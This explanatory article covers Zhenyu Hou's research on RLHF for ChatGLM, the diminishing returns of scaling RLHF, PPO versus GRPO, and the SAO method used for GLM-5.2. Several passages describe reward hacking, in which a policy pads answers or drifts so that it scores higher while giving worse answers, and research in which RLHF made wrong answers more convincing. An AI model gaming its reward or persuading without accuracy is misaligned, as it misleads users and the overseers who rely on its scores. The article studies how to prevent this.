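# Zhenyu Hou's research on training ChatGLM with human feedback and on reinforcement learning for reasoning

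## Who is Zhenyu Hou, and what is reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Zhenyu Hou is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who studies how to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after they have learned to predict text. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Hou is first author of three studies of the method. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) described how the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained its chatbot ChatGLM on people's preferences. Later that year, in *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that adding computing power to such training brings diminishing returns. In *T1*, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) changed the training method and got large gains in mathematical reasoning.

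### From graphs to language models

Hou earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Tsinghua between 2017 and 2021 and started a doctorate there in September 2021, according to Hou's website. Hou works in Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group and is advised by Yuxiao Dong and Jie Tang. The early papers in Hou's list of *Publications* are about graphs, or networks of linked items. One of them, GraphMAE (2022), hides part of the data attached to a network and trains a model to restore it, so the model can learn without human labels.

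By 2024 Hou had moved to language models. The ChatGLM study lists both Zhipu AI and Tsinghua as Hou's affiliations, while the two later studies list only Tsinghua. Hou's profile on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, lists Hou as a member of Z.ai, a name Zhipu AI now also uses. This suggests a working connection but doesn't prove employment.

It is unclear whether Hou is still a doctoral student at the end of 2026. The website lists Hou as one, but it is undated, and its newest entry is the release of the language model GLM-5, whose technical report dates from February 2026. That report is also the latest dated record of Hou's role.

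Several researchers are named Zhenyu Hou, and the *Zhenyu Hou* page on dblp, a large computer science bibliography, mixes this Hou's work with other people's papers on radar imaging and data storage. Hou's website lists the scaling study, *Does RLHF Scale?*, as a paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. But as of January 2026 dblp listed it only as a preprint, and T1 also cites it as one, so "preprint" is the safer label. T1 appeared at ICML 2025, a conference of the same rank, with Hou as first author.

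### Zhipu AI, GLM and ChatGLM

Zhipu AI grew out of a Tsinghua data-mining lab, according to *Z.ai/ Zhipu*, a podcast interview with Zixuan Li, who leads the company's global partnerships. Its founder is Jie Tang, Hou's adviser, whose letter to employees TechNode covered in *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). The university group and the company are therefore closely linked, and the technical reports on the company's models name both.

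GLM, short for General Language Model, began as a design for a language model that learns by filling in blanks in text. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes its history. The team released a first model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) in 2021, and GLM-130B in August 2022. ChatGPT's release then pushed the team to turn its model into an assistant, and ChatGLM went online as a free chatbot on March 14, 2023. The same day, the team released ChatGLM-6B, a much smaller version that anyone could download. The small model had been trained to act as an assistant mostly by imitating example answers. The team was only beginning to work out how to use human feedback properly, which is the subject of Hou's first study.

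Zhipu released GLM-5.4 to subscribers in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) reports that the company had completed [about US$5 billion in financing] two months earlier.

### Hou's credited roles

Hou's name appears in the reports on three generations of GLM, more prominently in the later two. The GLM-4 report of June 2024 lists 57 names alphabetically by first name and assigns no roles, so Hou's place near the end doesn't indicate how much Hou contributed. *GLM-4.5* (2025) names Aohan Zeng, Xin Lv, Qinkai Zheng and Hou as "Tech Leads" in its contribution list. *GLM-5* (2026) names seven, again including Hou. Hou's website mentions the title only for GLM-5.

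It is unclear how much of either model is Hou's work. Below the seven leads, the GLM-5 list has 48 core contributors and more than a hundred others. The work in the report ranges from gathering training text to adapting the model to seven makes of Chinese chip, and the list does not show which lead was responsible for which part. Hou may have led some of the reinforcement learning, but this is a guess based on the earlier papers. Authorship of the three studies is firmer evidence of Hou's contribution, though Hou shares the credit for those too. Each has between nine and eleven authors, and according to a note in the ChatGLM study, Hou and Yilin Niu contributed equally to it.

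### What Hou has said about safety

Hou has said very little in public about AI safety. Hou's website lists "alignment and safety tuning with practical deployment constraints" as one of three current interests. In the ChatGLM study, annotators judged safety by checking for harmful or toxic content and for content that might provoke controversy. These criteria cover what a chatbot tells its users, but not the larger risks that people also discuss as AI safety, such as systems that escape human control.

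T1's impact statement, a short passage on consequences for society, says the work should have positive effects on research and that there are many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." This is weak evidence of anyone's attitude, because the sentence follows standard wording that ICML offers and the paper has nine authors.

Jie Tang has been more outspoken than Hou. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, reported Tang's view that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. Nothing shows whether Hou shares this view. No talk or interview by Hou has turned up in Chinese or English. The public record consists of technical papers and a brief website, and what they omit is not evidence of Hou's opinions.

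### How the training works

The papers do describe a method in detail. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes late in a sequence of training stages. A request to plan a three-day trip to Beijing on a budget of under 5,000 can illustrate every stage. Hou and colleagues give it as an example of a clear, answerable prompt.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from a large amount of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. For GLM-4, the text came to about ten trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English. After this stage, the model knows a lot about Beijing's sights and hotel prices, but it has only learned to continue text. Given the request, it might produce an itinerary or three more requests like those people post on travel forums.

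Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with that. People write good answers to a range of prompts, perhaps including a Beijing itinerary, and the model trains on them with the same next-token prediction. The developers wrote most of these examples themselves for the first ChatGLM models. Zeng and colleagues found that real human prompts and interactions worked better for SFT than text from templates or other models. The resulting SFT model answers requests, though not always helpfully or safely.

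Adding more examples is difficult because expert answers are expensive to write and get harder to write as the model improves. Judging answers is easier than writing them. Someone who could not plan the trip well may still see that one itinerary exceeds the budget and another does not.

So the next step is to collect judgments. An annotator sees two itineraries for the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair, training minimizes this quantity:

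loss = −log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the result can be used as a probability. If the preferred itinerary scores two points higher than the other, σ gives 0.88 and the loss is small, about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both would not change it. A score therefore has no fixed meaning by itself, and a 3 for a travel plan need not be comparable with a 3 for a poem.

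For mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong, correctness labels can replace preferences. In the scaling study, Hou and colleagues trained a single reward model on both kinds of data and called the procedure RLHF, so the term sometimes covers training data that is not strictly human feedback.

The next step is reinforcement learning, which trains a copy of the SFT model called the policy model. The policy model produces a new itinerary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over many prompts, with no person judging the new answers. The usual algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy model. PPO often uses another network, the critic, to estimate how much reward a partly finished answer will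 eventually earn.

### The objective and the KL penalty

If the policy model were trained only to maximize its score, it would soon learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Suppose annotators tended to prefer longer itineraries, and the reward model learned to treat length as a sign of quality. The policy model could then raise its score by padding every day in Beijing with filler. Raising the score while making the answer worse is known as reward hacking.

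The standard defence is to charge the policy model for moving away from where it started. In all three studies the basic objective is the reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model, usually the SFT model. Written out, training tries to maximize the average, over prompts x and the policy model's own answers y, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy model gives to the answer, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model gives to it. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no deduction. If the policy model is much more likely to give the answer than the SFT model is, the deduction is large. If it is less likely to, the answer gets a small bonus, but the average of the logarithm is never negative. That average is the Kullback–Leibler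 (KL) divergence, so the deduction is called the KL penalty, and β sets its weight.

Suppose a plain itinerary scores 2 and is equally likely under both models, while a padded one scores 3 but has a log ratio of 20. With β at 0.1, the penalty lowers the padded itinerary's score to 3 − 2 = 1, so the plain one wins. With β at 0.01, the padded itinerary scores 2.8 after the penalty and wins. A log ratio of 20 means the answer is almost 500 million times more likely than before. Because the ratio builds up token by token, a 250-token answer can reach it with an average increase of only about 8% in each token's probability.

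The objective also has an exact mathematical solution. The ideal policy model multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so they add up to one. An extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Real training does not reach this ideal, but the formula shows how much the result depends on the SFT model. If the SFT model would almost never give an answer, the policy model starts with almost no chance of giving it, and has to produce it by chance at least once before any reward can reinforce it.

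The three studies give slightly different reasons for the penalty. The ChatGLM study uses it because the reward only approximates human preference and may be wrong, and because the penalty helps keep training stable. The scaling study uses it to prevent the model from degenerating. In T1, Hou and colleagues accept that it guards against reward hacking and forgetting, but they also say that a fixed reference model can limit the improvement that training is supposed to produce. They therefore weakened the constraint by updating the reference model to follow behind the policy model.

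## How was ChatGLM trained on human preferences, and did it work?

Hou, Yilin Niu and nine colleagues described ChatGLM's preference training in April 2024. The training worked to a limited extent. Annotators preferred the preference-trained model's answers about twice as often as those of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, but they called more than half of the comparisons a tie and saw almost no difference in mathematics.

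### Collecting the judgments

Comparing two answers is of little use if the question makes no sense, so Hou and colleagues screened prompts for intention (the user wants something definite), meaning (the wording is clear) and answerability (a chatbot is able to answer). The request for a budget trip to Beijing meets all three conditions, while "Make it shorter" with no text attached does not.

Annotators then made 221,866 comparisons between pairs of answers, weighing helpfulness and safety together and recording one overall preference each time. A single label keeps the annotation simple but doesn't show whether an answer lost because it was unhelpful or harmful.

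### Training the reward model

Hou and colleagues trained the reward model on these pairs with the pairwise loss. To keep it from using length as a shortcut, they grouped the pairs by how much the two answers differed in length, then balanced each group so that the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. A model that relied only on length would then be right half the time.

Balancing the totals does not remove every link between length and preference. If annotators preferred long travel plans and short arithmetic answers, the totals could balance while length still predicted the winner within each kind of task.

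The team also added a penalty on the square of each score. The pairwise loss is the same for scores of 12 and 10 as for 1 and −1, because it depends only on the difference between them. The squares add up to 244 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so the penalty pushes the model towards scores centred on zero.

The final 32-billion-parameter (32B) reward model matched human preferences on 65% of test pairs and the 6B version on 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Random errors at this rate don't necessarily ruin the training, because they partly cancel out over thousands of answers. Consistent errors are worse, because the model being trained can learn to exploit them for higher scores without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking.

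Before reinforcement learning began, Hou and colleagues used the reward model to filter the prompts once more. The policy model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the team dropped the prompt if their scores hardly varied, because equal scores don't indicate which answers the training should favor. However, the filter may discard a useful prompt if the reward model gives correct and flawed proofs similar scores.

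### Subtracting a reference answer's reward

Even after these steps, the reward model's scores differed widely between tasks and between prompts within a task. Hou and colleagues dealt with this by generating one reference answer per prompt in advance and subtracting its reward:

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) − KL penalty

Suppose a poem scores 5 and its reference poem 4.5, while a solution to a mathematics problem scores −1 and its reference −2. The poem has a much higher raw score, but subtracting the reference scores leaves the poem with 0.5 and the solution with 1.0, so the solution counts as the greater improvement. The subtraction corrects for how high a task's scores generally are, but not for how widely they vary. If mathematics scores vary more than poetry scores, a one-point gain in mathematics still means less than a one-point gain in poetry.

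Subtracting the reference does not change the ideal policy model. Every answer to a prompt loses the same amount, so the ranking of the answers stays the same, and the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. But the subtraction can improve training. Early on, the critic has not yet learned that poems usually score high, so a mediocre poem with a raw score of 5 seems much better than expected, and training reinforces it. Subtracting the reference makes rewards start near zero for every task. The team found training stable enough to do without the usual normalization of rewards.

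Hou and colleagues tested the idea by training the 32B model with and without the reference, under otherwise identical settings. Reward improved about equally in both runs, and the run with the reference had a steadier training loss. They describe the run *without* the reference as "drifting less far from the original SFT model, as expected." That would count against the method they recommend, so they probably swapped the two runs by mistake. They measured reward and divergence, not the quality of the answers, so the comparison cannot show that the reference made ChatGLM better.

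Better evidence comes from outside the team. Shen, Zhang and colleagues published much the same idea a month earlier in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024), but they subtracted the average reward of several reference answers. They tested it on a 7B Llama model, with GPT-4 as judge and people deciding the cases where GPT-4 was inconsistent or saw a tie. Their method beat plain PPO by 6 to 28 percentage points, depending on the task. A few rows of their results add up to more than 100%, so the exact margins may be inaccurate.

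Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, later compared several ways of transforming rewards on a 2B model. Among functions that keep the reward within a fixed range, training with those that first subtracted a reference reward produced better answers than training with those that did not. One reference answer per prompt was enough. These results support subtracting a reference reward only when the reward is also kept within a fixed range, which ChatGLM's was not.

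Fu and colleagues also tried a penalty in reward-model training that resembles ChatGLM's squared-score term, but it did not prevent reward hacking. After one pass through the data, the model trained with that reward model won 0% of comparisons with its own SFT version, and plain PPO won 0.4%. ChatGLM avoided such a collapse, but the squared-score penalty is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Forgetting

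Preference training also made the model worse at some things it could already do. When asked "who are you?", it introduced itself as ChatGLM after SFT, but as an AI assistant after reinforcement learning. It also began to make errors in JSON, a strict data format that other software reads. A single missing bracket can make JSON output unusable, even though a person would hardly notice it.

Hou and colleagues suggest two causes. The prompts used for reinforcement learning differed from the SFT data, and the reward model may have missed such fine details. The KL penalty only partly protects against this, because training computes it only on the reinforcement learning prompts. If few of those prompts ask for JSON, the model can lose that skill with little increase in the penalty.

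The remedy was to keep some imitation in the training. At each step, the team added the ordinary next-token loss on a small set of human-written examples for the affected tasks:

total loss = −reward − β · Σ log π(y|x)

The sum runs over those examples, so the loss rises when the model becomes less likely to reproduce them. This is a sensible fix for known failures, but someone has to notice each failure and supply examples of the right behaviour. Hou and colleagues did not report how much forgetting it prevented.

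### PPO and DPO

The team trained models with PPO and also with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no critic and no fresh answers during training. DPO follows from the earlier formula for the ideal policy model. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels in a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, so the rest can replace the reward model's scores in the pairwise loss. Training then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with each measured against its probability under the SFT model.

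Standard DPO doesn't need a reward model, but Hou and colleagues used theirs to pick better and worse answers from ChatGLM's own output. This let them make new training pairs without new annotation.

PPO and DPO place different demands on hardware. In PPO, generating answers took more than 80% of the training time. A large model has to be split across many chips, and one common way is to put different layers on different chips. This works well for training on finished text. During generation, however, each token must pass through every layer before the next can start, so most of the chips would sit idle for each of the hundreds or thousands of tokens in an answer. For PPO, the team therefore split the calculations within each layer and ran copies of the model on different prompts. DPO learns from answers written beforehand, so the team could also put different layers on different chips.

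### What GPT-4 preferred

Hou and colleagues measured the results on AlignBench, a set of 683 Chinese questions in eight categories, with GPT-4 as the judge. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *AlignBench*, explain that GPT-4 sees a reference answer, which it drafted itself and people corrected, and gives the model's answer a score from 1 to 10. The reference counts as an 8. These are the overall scores, with the average length of the answers:

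| Model | AlignBench score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6B, SFT | 4.58 | 255 |
| 6B, DPO | 4.80 | 428 |
| 6B, PPO | 4.90 | 237 |
| 32B, SFT | 6.37 | 306 |
| 32B, DPO | 6.68 | 411 |
| 32B, PPO | 6.75 | 380 |

PPO and DPO both beat SFT at both model sizes. Hou and colleagues also report that PPO did slightly better than DPO, but for the 32B model that lead depends on the logic category. DPO led in four categories, including mathematics and writing, and PPO led in three. PPO scored 6.02 on logic against DPO's 5.60, and mathematics and logic together make up half of the overall score, although they account for only 204 of the 683 questions. If the two methods had tied on the 92 logic questions, DPO would have won overall by about 0.04.

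GPT-4 is also a less precise judge than its decimal scores might lead readers to think. Liu and colleagues collected human ratings of 3,200 answers from eight models. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.998 with the human ratings when averaged by model, but only 0.64 for individual answers. The eight models ranged from GPT-4 itself to a weak 7B model, so GPT-4 can clearly tell good models from bad ones, but this is little evidence that it can reliably detect a difference of 0.07.

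AlignBench comes from the same Tsinghua group and company as ChatGLM, and several people worked on both papers. This overlap did not obviously favour ChatGLM. Liu and colleagues used three models, including an earlier ChatGLM, to find easy questions, and threw out the half of the questions on which the three did best.

### What people preferred

The human evaluation compared the 32B PPO model with its SFT version on 400 Chinese prompts, 50 in each of eight areas. Two annotators judged each pair of answers and were told to call a tie unless one was clearly better. PPO won 30%, lost 15% and tied 55%, so it won twice as often as it lost. The "15% more wins" in the abstract is the difference between the win and loss rates in percentage points.

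Hou and colleagues give shares for each area, which convert to these counts out of 50:

| Area | PPO wins | Ties | SFT wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 20 | 26 | 4 |
| Role play | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| Knowledge | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| Programming | 11 | 36 | 3 |
| Semantic extraction | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Multilingual | 16 | 22 | 12 |
| Logic | 10 | 32 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 35 | 7 |

In total, PPO won 119 comparisons and lost 59. If the two models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about once in 100,000 tests, so the overall preference is almost certainly real. In mathematics, PPO won 8 comparisons and lost 7, which is no evidence of improvement.

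Hou and colleagues attribute the pattern to human preferences leaning towards style and formatting more than deep reasoning. The human test fits this explanation well, but the AlignBench scores fit it less well. The 32B model gained more from PPO in logic (0.60 points) than in writing (0.47). The 6B model gained 0.86 in mathematics and got slightly worse at role play.

The programming result is narrow because most of those prompts asked for practical guidance, such as how to set up a software package on Linux. In the team's experience, the reward model still struggled to find errors in code.

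The improvement on knowledge questions is similarly doubtful. Annotators preferred PPO's answers by 18 to 7, but on AlignBench, where the judge has a checked reference answer, the 32B model's score for professional knowledge fell from 7.47 to 7.27. Both results could be right, since the questions were different, but the training may have made answers more persuasive without making them more accurate. Fu and colleagues cite later research in which RLHF did make incorrect answers more convincing.

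### Did longer answers earn the points?

GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, and the 32B model's answers grew longer by about 34% with DPO and 24% with PPO. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain in creative writing. They also state that every trained model wrote more than its SFT version, but by their own figures the 6B PPO model wrote less, averaging 237 tokens compared with 255 for the SFT version.

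The mistake obscures some of the team's best evidence. The 6B PPO model scored 0.32 points above its SFT version with answers 7% shorter, so length cannot explain that gain. At both sizes, PPO also scored higher than DPO with shorter answers. The case for DPO is weaker because the 6B DPO model gained 0.22 points with answers 67% longer. For the 32B model, separating length from quality would require a test that controls for length, which the team did not run.

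Balancing the training data therefore did not stop answers from getting longer, though some of the added length may have been useful. Length bias has persisted since ChatGLM's pipeline, and in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues describe notable limitations in the existing remedies.

### Safety had no test of its own

Annotators considered safety when they chose between answers, but Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the training made ChatGLM safer. Neither AlignBench nor the human test has a safety category, so ChatGLM could have become more helpful but less safe, or the reverse.

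Preference and safety sometimes conflict. Shen and colleagues used a public dataset in which annotators had labeled the two separately. Before training, they removed pairs in which the preferred answer was marked unsafe. Nobody could have identified such pairs from ChatGLM's single label.

### What GLM-4 took from this work

In the GLM-4 report, published two months later, Zeng and colleagues cite Hou's study when they name RLHF as part of GLM-4's alignment stage, and they list its pipeline among the techniques used for the latest models. They attribute most of the alignment to SFT, but write that RLHF further helped with unwanted refusals, safety, answers that mixed two languages, and coherence over several turns of conversation.

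How much RLHF improved GLM-4 is unknown, because Zeng and colleagues do not compare the model before and after it. They also do not specify whether the final model used PPO, DPO or both. GLM-4 scored 8.00 on a revised AlignBench, level with GPT-4 Turbo, but that score reflects the whole training process and only shows how the models compared in 2024.

In a separate safety test, GLM-4 scored 87.2 on a Chinese benchmark, against 89.7 for the best GPT-4 version and 87.5 for Claude 3 Opus. The team had removed highly sensitive questions that the companies' filters might block, and the test again included no comparison with a model trained without RLHF.

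The GLM team developed another method for mathematics, where human preferences had helped least. They trained a model to critique mathematical solutions and used its judgments to select answers for further fine-tuning and then DPO (*ChatGLM-Math*, 2024). This required only a little human work, all of it in training the critic. GLM-4's mathematics score on AlignBench rose from 7.20 in the January 2024 version to 7.89 in the May version, but the team had also improved the pretraining, so the new method may account for only part of the gain.

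## Does training on human feedback keep improving with more computing power?

In December 2024, Hou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) keeps improving with more computing power only up to a point. They trained more than 20 models and got most of the benefit from modest amounts of computing power. In pretraining, by contrast, larger models and more text have brought fairly predictable improvements. OpenAI had recently shown with its o1 model that reinforcement learning could greatly improve reasoning, but had not disclosed how. Hou and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF could do the same with more data and hardware.

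### What the team varied

Most runs started from a 9B GLM-4 model after supervised fine-tuning. The team varied how many answers the policy model wrote per prompt during training (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16) and whether a 9B or a 32B reward model scored them. Other runs used policy models of up to 200B parameters, with reward models of 32B and 200B.

For mathematics and programming, the reward model learned from correctness labels instead of preferences, with this loss:

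loss = −[ c · log p + (1 − c) · log(1 − p) ]

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the model's estimated probability that the answer is correct. For a correct answer, the loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1. Most of the main results are about reasoning, so they concern learned reward models in general more than human preferences.

### More answers and a larger reward model

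The SFT model averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks: MATH and GSM8K (mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming) and MMLU (general knowledge). These are the averages after training with PPO and with GRPO, an algorithm that does without a critic:

| Reward model | Answers per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 9B | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
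| 32B | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

All eight runs beat the SFT model, so the training helped. But with PPO and the 32B reward model, four times as many answers per prompt added only 0.1 points. The larger reward model with 4 answers also did better than the smaller one with 16. Hou and colleagues recommend 4 or 8 answers and consider a larger reward model worth the extra computing power. They report no repeated runs of the same setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

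The overall average understates the progress in reasoning because it includes MMLU, which fell from 71.4 to 69.4 in the PPO run with the 32B reward model and 16 answers. The average of the other four benchmarks rose from 45.6 to 49.6 in that run. That average was already 49.2 with 4 answers, so these gains also level off as the number of answers grows.

By contrast, on the chat parts of AlignBench, which don't test mathematics or reasoning, the smaller reward model gave better results, and scores dropped markedly with 16 answers. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model learned the noise in the preference data.

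Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, found a similar split and offered another explanation. They trained preference models of 1.5B to 72B parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using votes as labels. More data made models of every size better at spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers. It also improved the 72B model on all six tests with definite right answers, but the 1.5B model on none. On tests based on the preferences of people or GPT-4, more data did not help models of any size.

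Style was part of the reason. Early in training, the preference model chose correctly in 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of pairs in which the shorter one had. More training raised the lower figure, so the model came to depend less on length and would disagree more often with a judge that favors long answers. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the 72B model generally did better than the 7B model, but more data still brought no improvement. AlignBench also uses GPT-4 as its judge, so GPT-4's bias toward long answers may partly explain why the larger reward model did badly there.

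### Higher rewards without better answers

Adding prompts did not help much either. PPO raised the reward steadily over more than 200,000 prompts. Scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at first but then barely moved, so a higher reward no longer meant better answers.

Hou and colleagues suggest that the reward model was too inaccurate, which is plausible because ChatGLM's earlier 32B reward model matched human preferences on only 65% of pairs. Best-of-N can test this without further training. The policy model generates N answers, and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. On the four reasoning benchmarks, Best-of-N improved scores considerably more than PPO did with N answers per prompt.

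A reward model that can pick out good answers can't be all that bad, and Hou and colleagues take the gap as a sign that policy training could be better. But the gap need not count against the diagnosis, because Best-of-N is an easier test for the reward model. With N at 16, Best-of-N can make no answer more than 16 times as likely as it was under the SFT model, so the reward model mostly judges answers like those it learned from. Only the KL penalty restrains PPO, so it can drift towards answers that the SFT model would almost never write and that the reward model overrates. Best-of-N also writes N answers to every test question, while the trained model writes one.

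Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found such overrated answers at ByteDance. They added five million prompts to an original one million and saw no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. About 90% of the new prompts got scores above 0.5, but the team read the answers and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references.

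How long test scores kept rising depended on how the team scored the answers. Where programs could check the answers, for instance by running code, test scores rose throughout training. Where the reward model had a correct answer for comparison, they rose until about step 2,800, and where it had only the best of several SFT answers, until about step 2,100. This is good evidence for Hou's diagnosis, though the ByteDance team also blames a loss of variety in the model's answers.

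To fix this, they kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores and started training with programming and mathematics. This raised overall scores by 1.1 to 1.4 points over ordinary PPO, with similar gains for a 25B and a 150B model. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results.

### Improving the reward model

If the reward model is the bottleneck, better training data for it should help. Hou and colleagues tested this with 11,000 mathematics questions. They could collect 55,000 solutions by taking five for every question or 40 for each of an eighth of the questions. For the same number of solutions, using more questions produced a better reward model, especially when it chose among 64 answers rather than 4.

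They also compared outcome reward models, which score only the whole answer, with process reward models, which score each step. To label a step without human annotators, they had a model continue the solution from that step several times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They did this only for mathematics.

The process reward models picked better answers than the outcome reward models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, at every size tested. Elsewhere the results were inconsistent. The 9B process model was better on LiveCodeBench and worse on GPQA, and the reverse was true for the 32B model. The team therefore used outcome reward models for all policy training, and the study does not show whether scoring steps would let reinforcement learning scale further.

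### Do larger models benefit less?

The most discouraging result was that larger policy models gained less from the training. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4 points for the 9B policy model to 1.9 for the 200B one.

A 32B reward model may be unable to find the mistakes of a much larger policy model, but that does not fully explain the smaller gains, since gains also shrank with the 200B reward model.

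Larger models also start with fewer mistakes to correct. After SFT, the 9B model got about 32% of these questions right, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. The 200B model's gain of 1.9 points would have removed the same share only if that model had started at about 71%. That would be a very large lead over the 9B model, so having fewer mistakes to correct probably explains only part of the decline in gains.

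Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that larger models learn *more* efficiently. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B to 72B parameters on mathematics and ran each setting three times. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so there was no learned reward model to fool. Their results fit this formula:

log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

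L is the share of test questions the model gets wrong, C is the computing power spent on training, and N is the model's size. E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) is the rate of learning, which grows with size towards a limit K. In one fit, K is 0.135 and N₀ is 13.1 billion. With these values, ten times the computing power removes about 10% of a 7B model's errors, 20% of a 32B model's and 23% of a 72B model's, so greater size still helps beyond 32B, but much less.

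This suggests that the reward model caused much of the trouble in Hou's study. However, the studies also measure progress differently. Tan and colleagues measured the proportion of errors removed, while Hou's team counted points gained, which makes models with few errors left look worse. Tan's result is also narrow, since training on mathematics barely changed scores in programming and science, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

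The two studies had more similar findings on data. Tan and colleagues found that repeating the same questions up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, so a lack of new prompts was not the main constraint in their study either. They also found that the best number of answers per prompt increased with the computing budget, so Hou's advice of 4 or 8 may be too low for very large training runs.

### PPO and GRPO

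PPO and GRPO differ in how they measure whether an answer was better than expected. PPO's critic makes a new prediction after each token, which can show where an answer went wrong. However, the critic is a second large network to store and train.

GRPO instead compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and every token in an answer gets the same value. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

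In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the averages for PPO and GRPO were never more than 0.3 points apart. The gap may be small partly because the team also normalized rewards within each group for PPO, so their PPO already contained much of GRPO. They also had to shrink GRPO's negative rewards to keep it stable. GRPO moved further from the SFT model and wrote longer answers, while PPO's reward rose more steadily.

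### Why GLM-5.2 went back to a critic

The choice matters more for agents, which may spend hours on a task and use tools. Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the tasks ran so long that the team split attempts into pieces, which made it hard to average them as a group.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce the new method, SAO, in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They state that Z.ai used it to train GLM-5.2 on agent tasks. Hou and Yujiang Li contributed equally and did the work as interns at Z.ai. There is no record of who decided to use SAO for GLM-5.2.

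Suppose a model attempts the same programming task eight times, and seven attempts take ten minutes while the last takes two hours. GRPO can't compare them until the last one finishes. If training continues on other tasks meanwhile, the seven early attempts come from an outdated version of the model by the time they are used. With SAO, the model makes one attempt per task and trains on it as soon as it is finished, using the critic's prediction instead of the group average.

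This makes the critic's quality very important. The team gave it more training beforehand and updated it twice for each policy model update. They also froze its attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another, because training them was unstable. To limit the effect of outdated attempts, they ignored any token whose probability had changed too much since the model wrote it.

They compared the methods on a 30B Qwen model. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. GRPO with the same token filter remained stable, but SAO beat it by about 4 points on each of four mathematics benchmarks and scored 29.8% against its 27.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. SAO with the filter but without the critic improvements led by only 0.7 to 2.7 points in mathematics. Replacing the group with an ordinary critic therefore improved results fairly little by itself, which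 fits the near-tie of 2024. Hou and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to smaller models or to RLHF without agents.

Groups of answers to the same prompt may still be useful early in training, when answers are short and waiting for the slowest one takes little time. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a method that starts with eight answers to each of 16 prompts and later switches to one answer to each of 128. Training on a reasoning task took 28.9 hours with this method and 31.8 hours with single answers throughout. GRPO took 51.5 hours, or 36.4 hours when more of the chips were used to generate answers.

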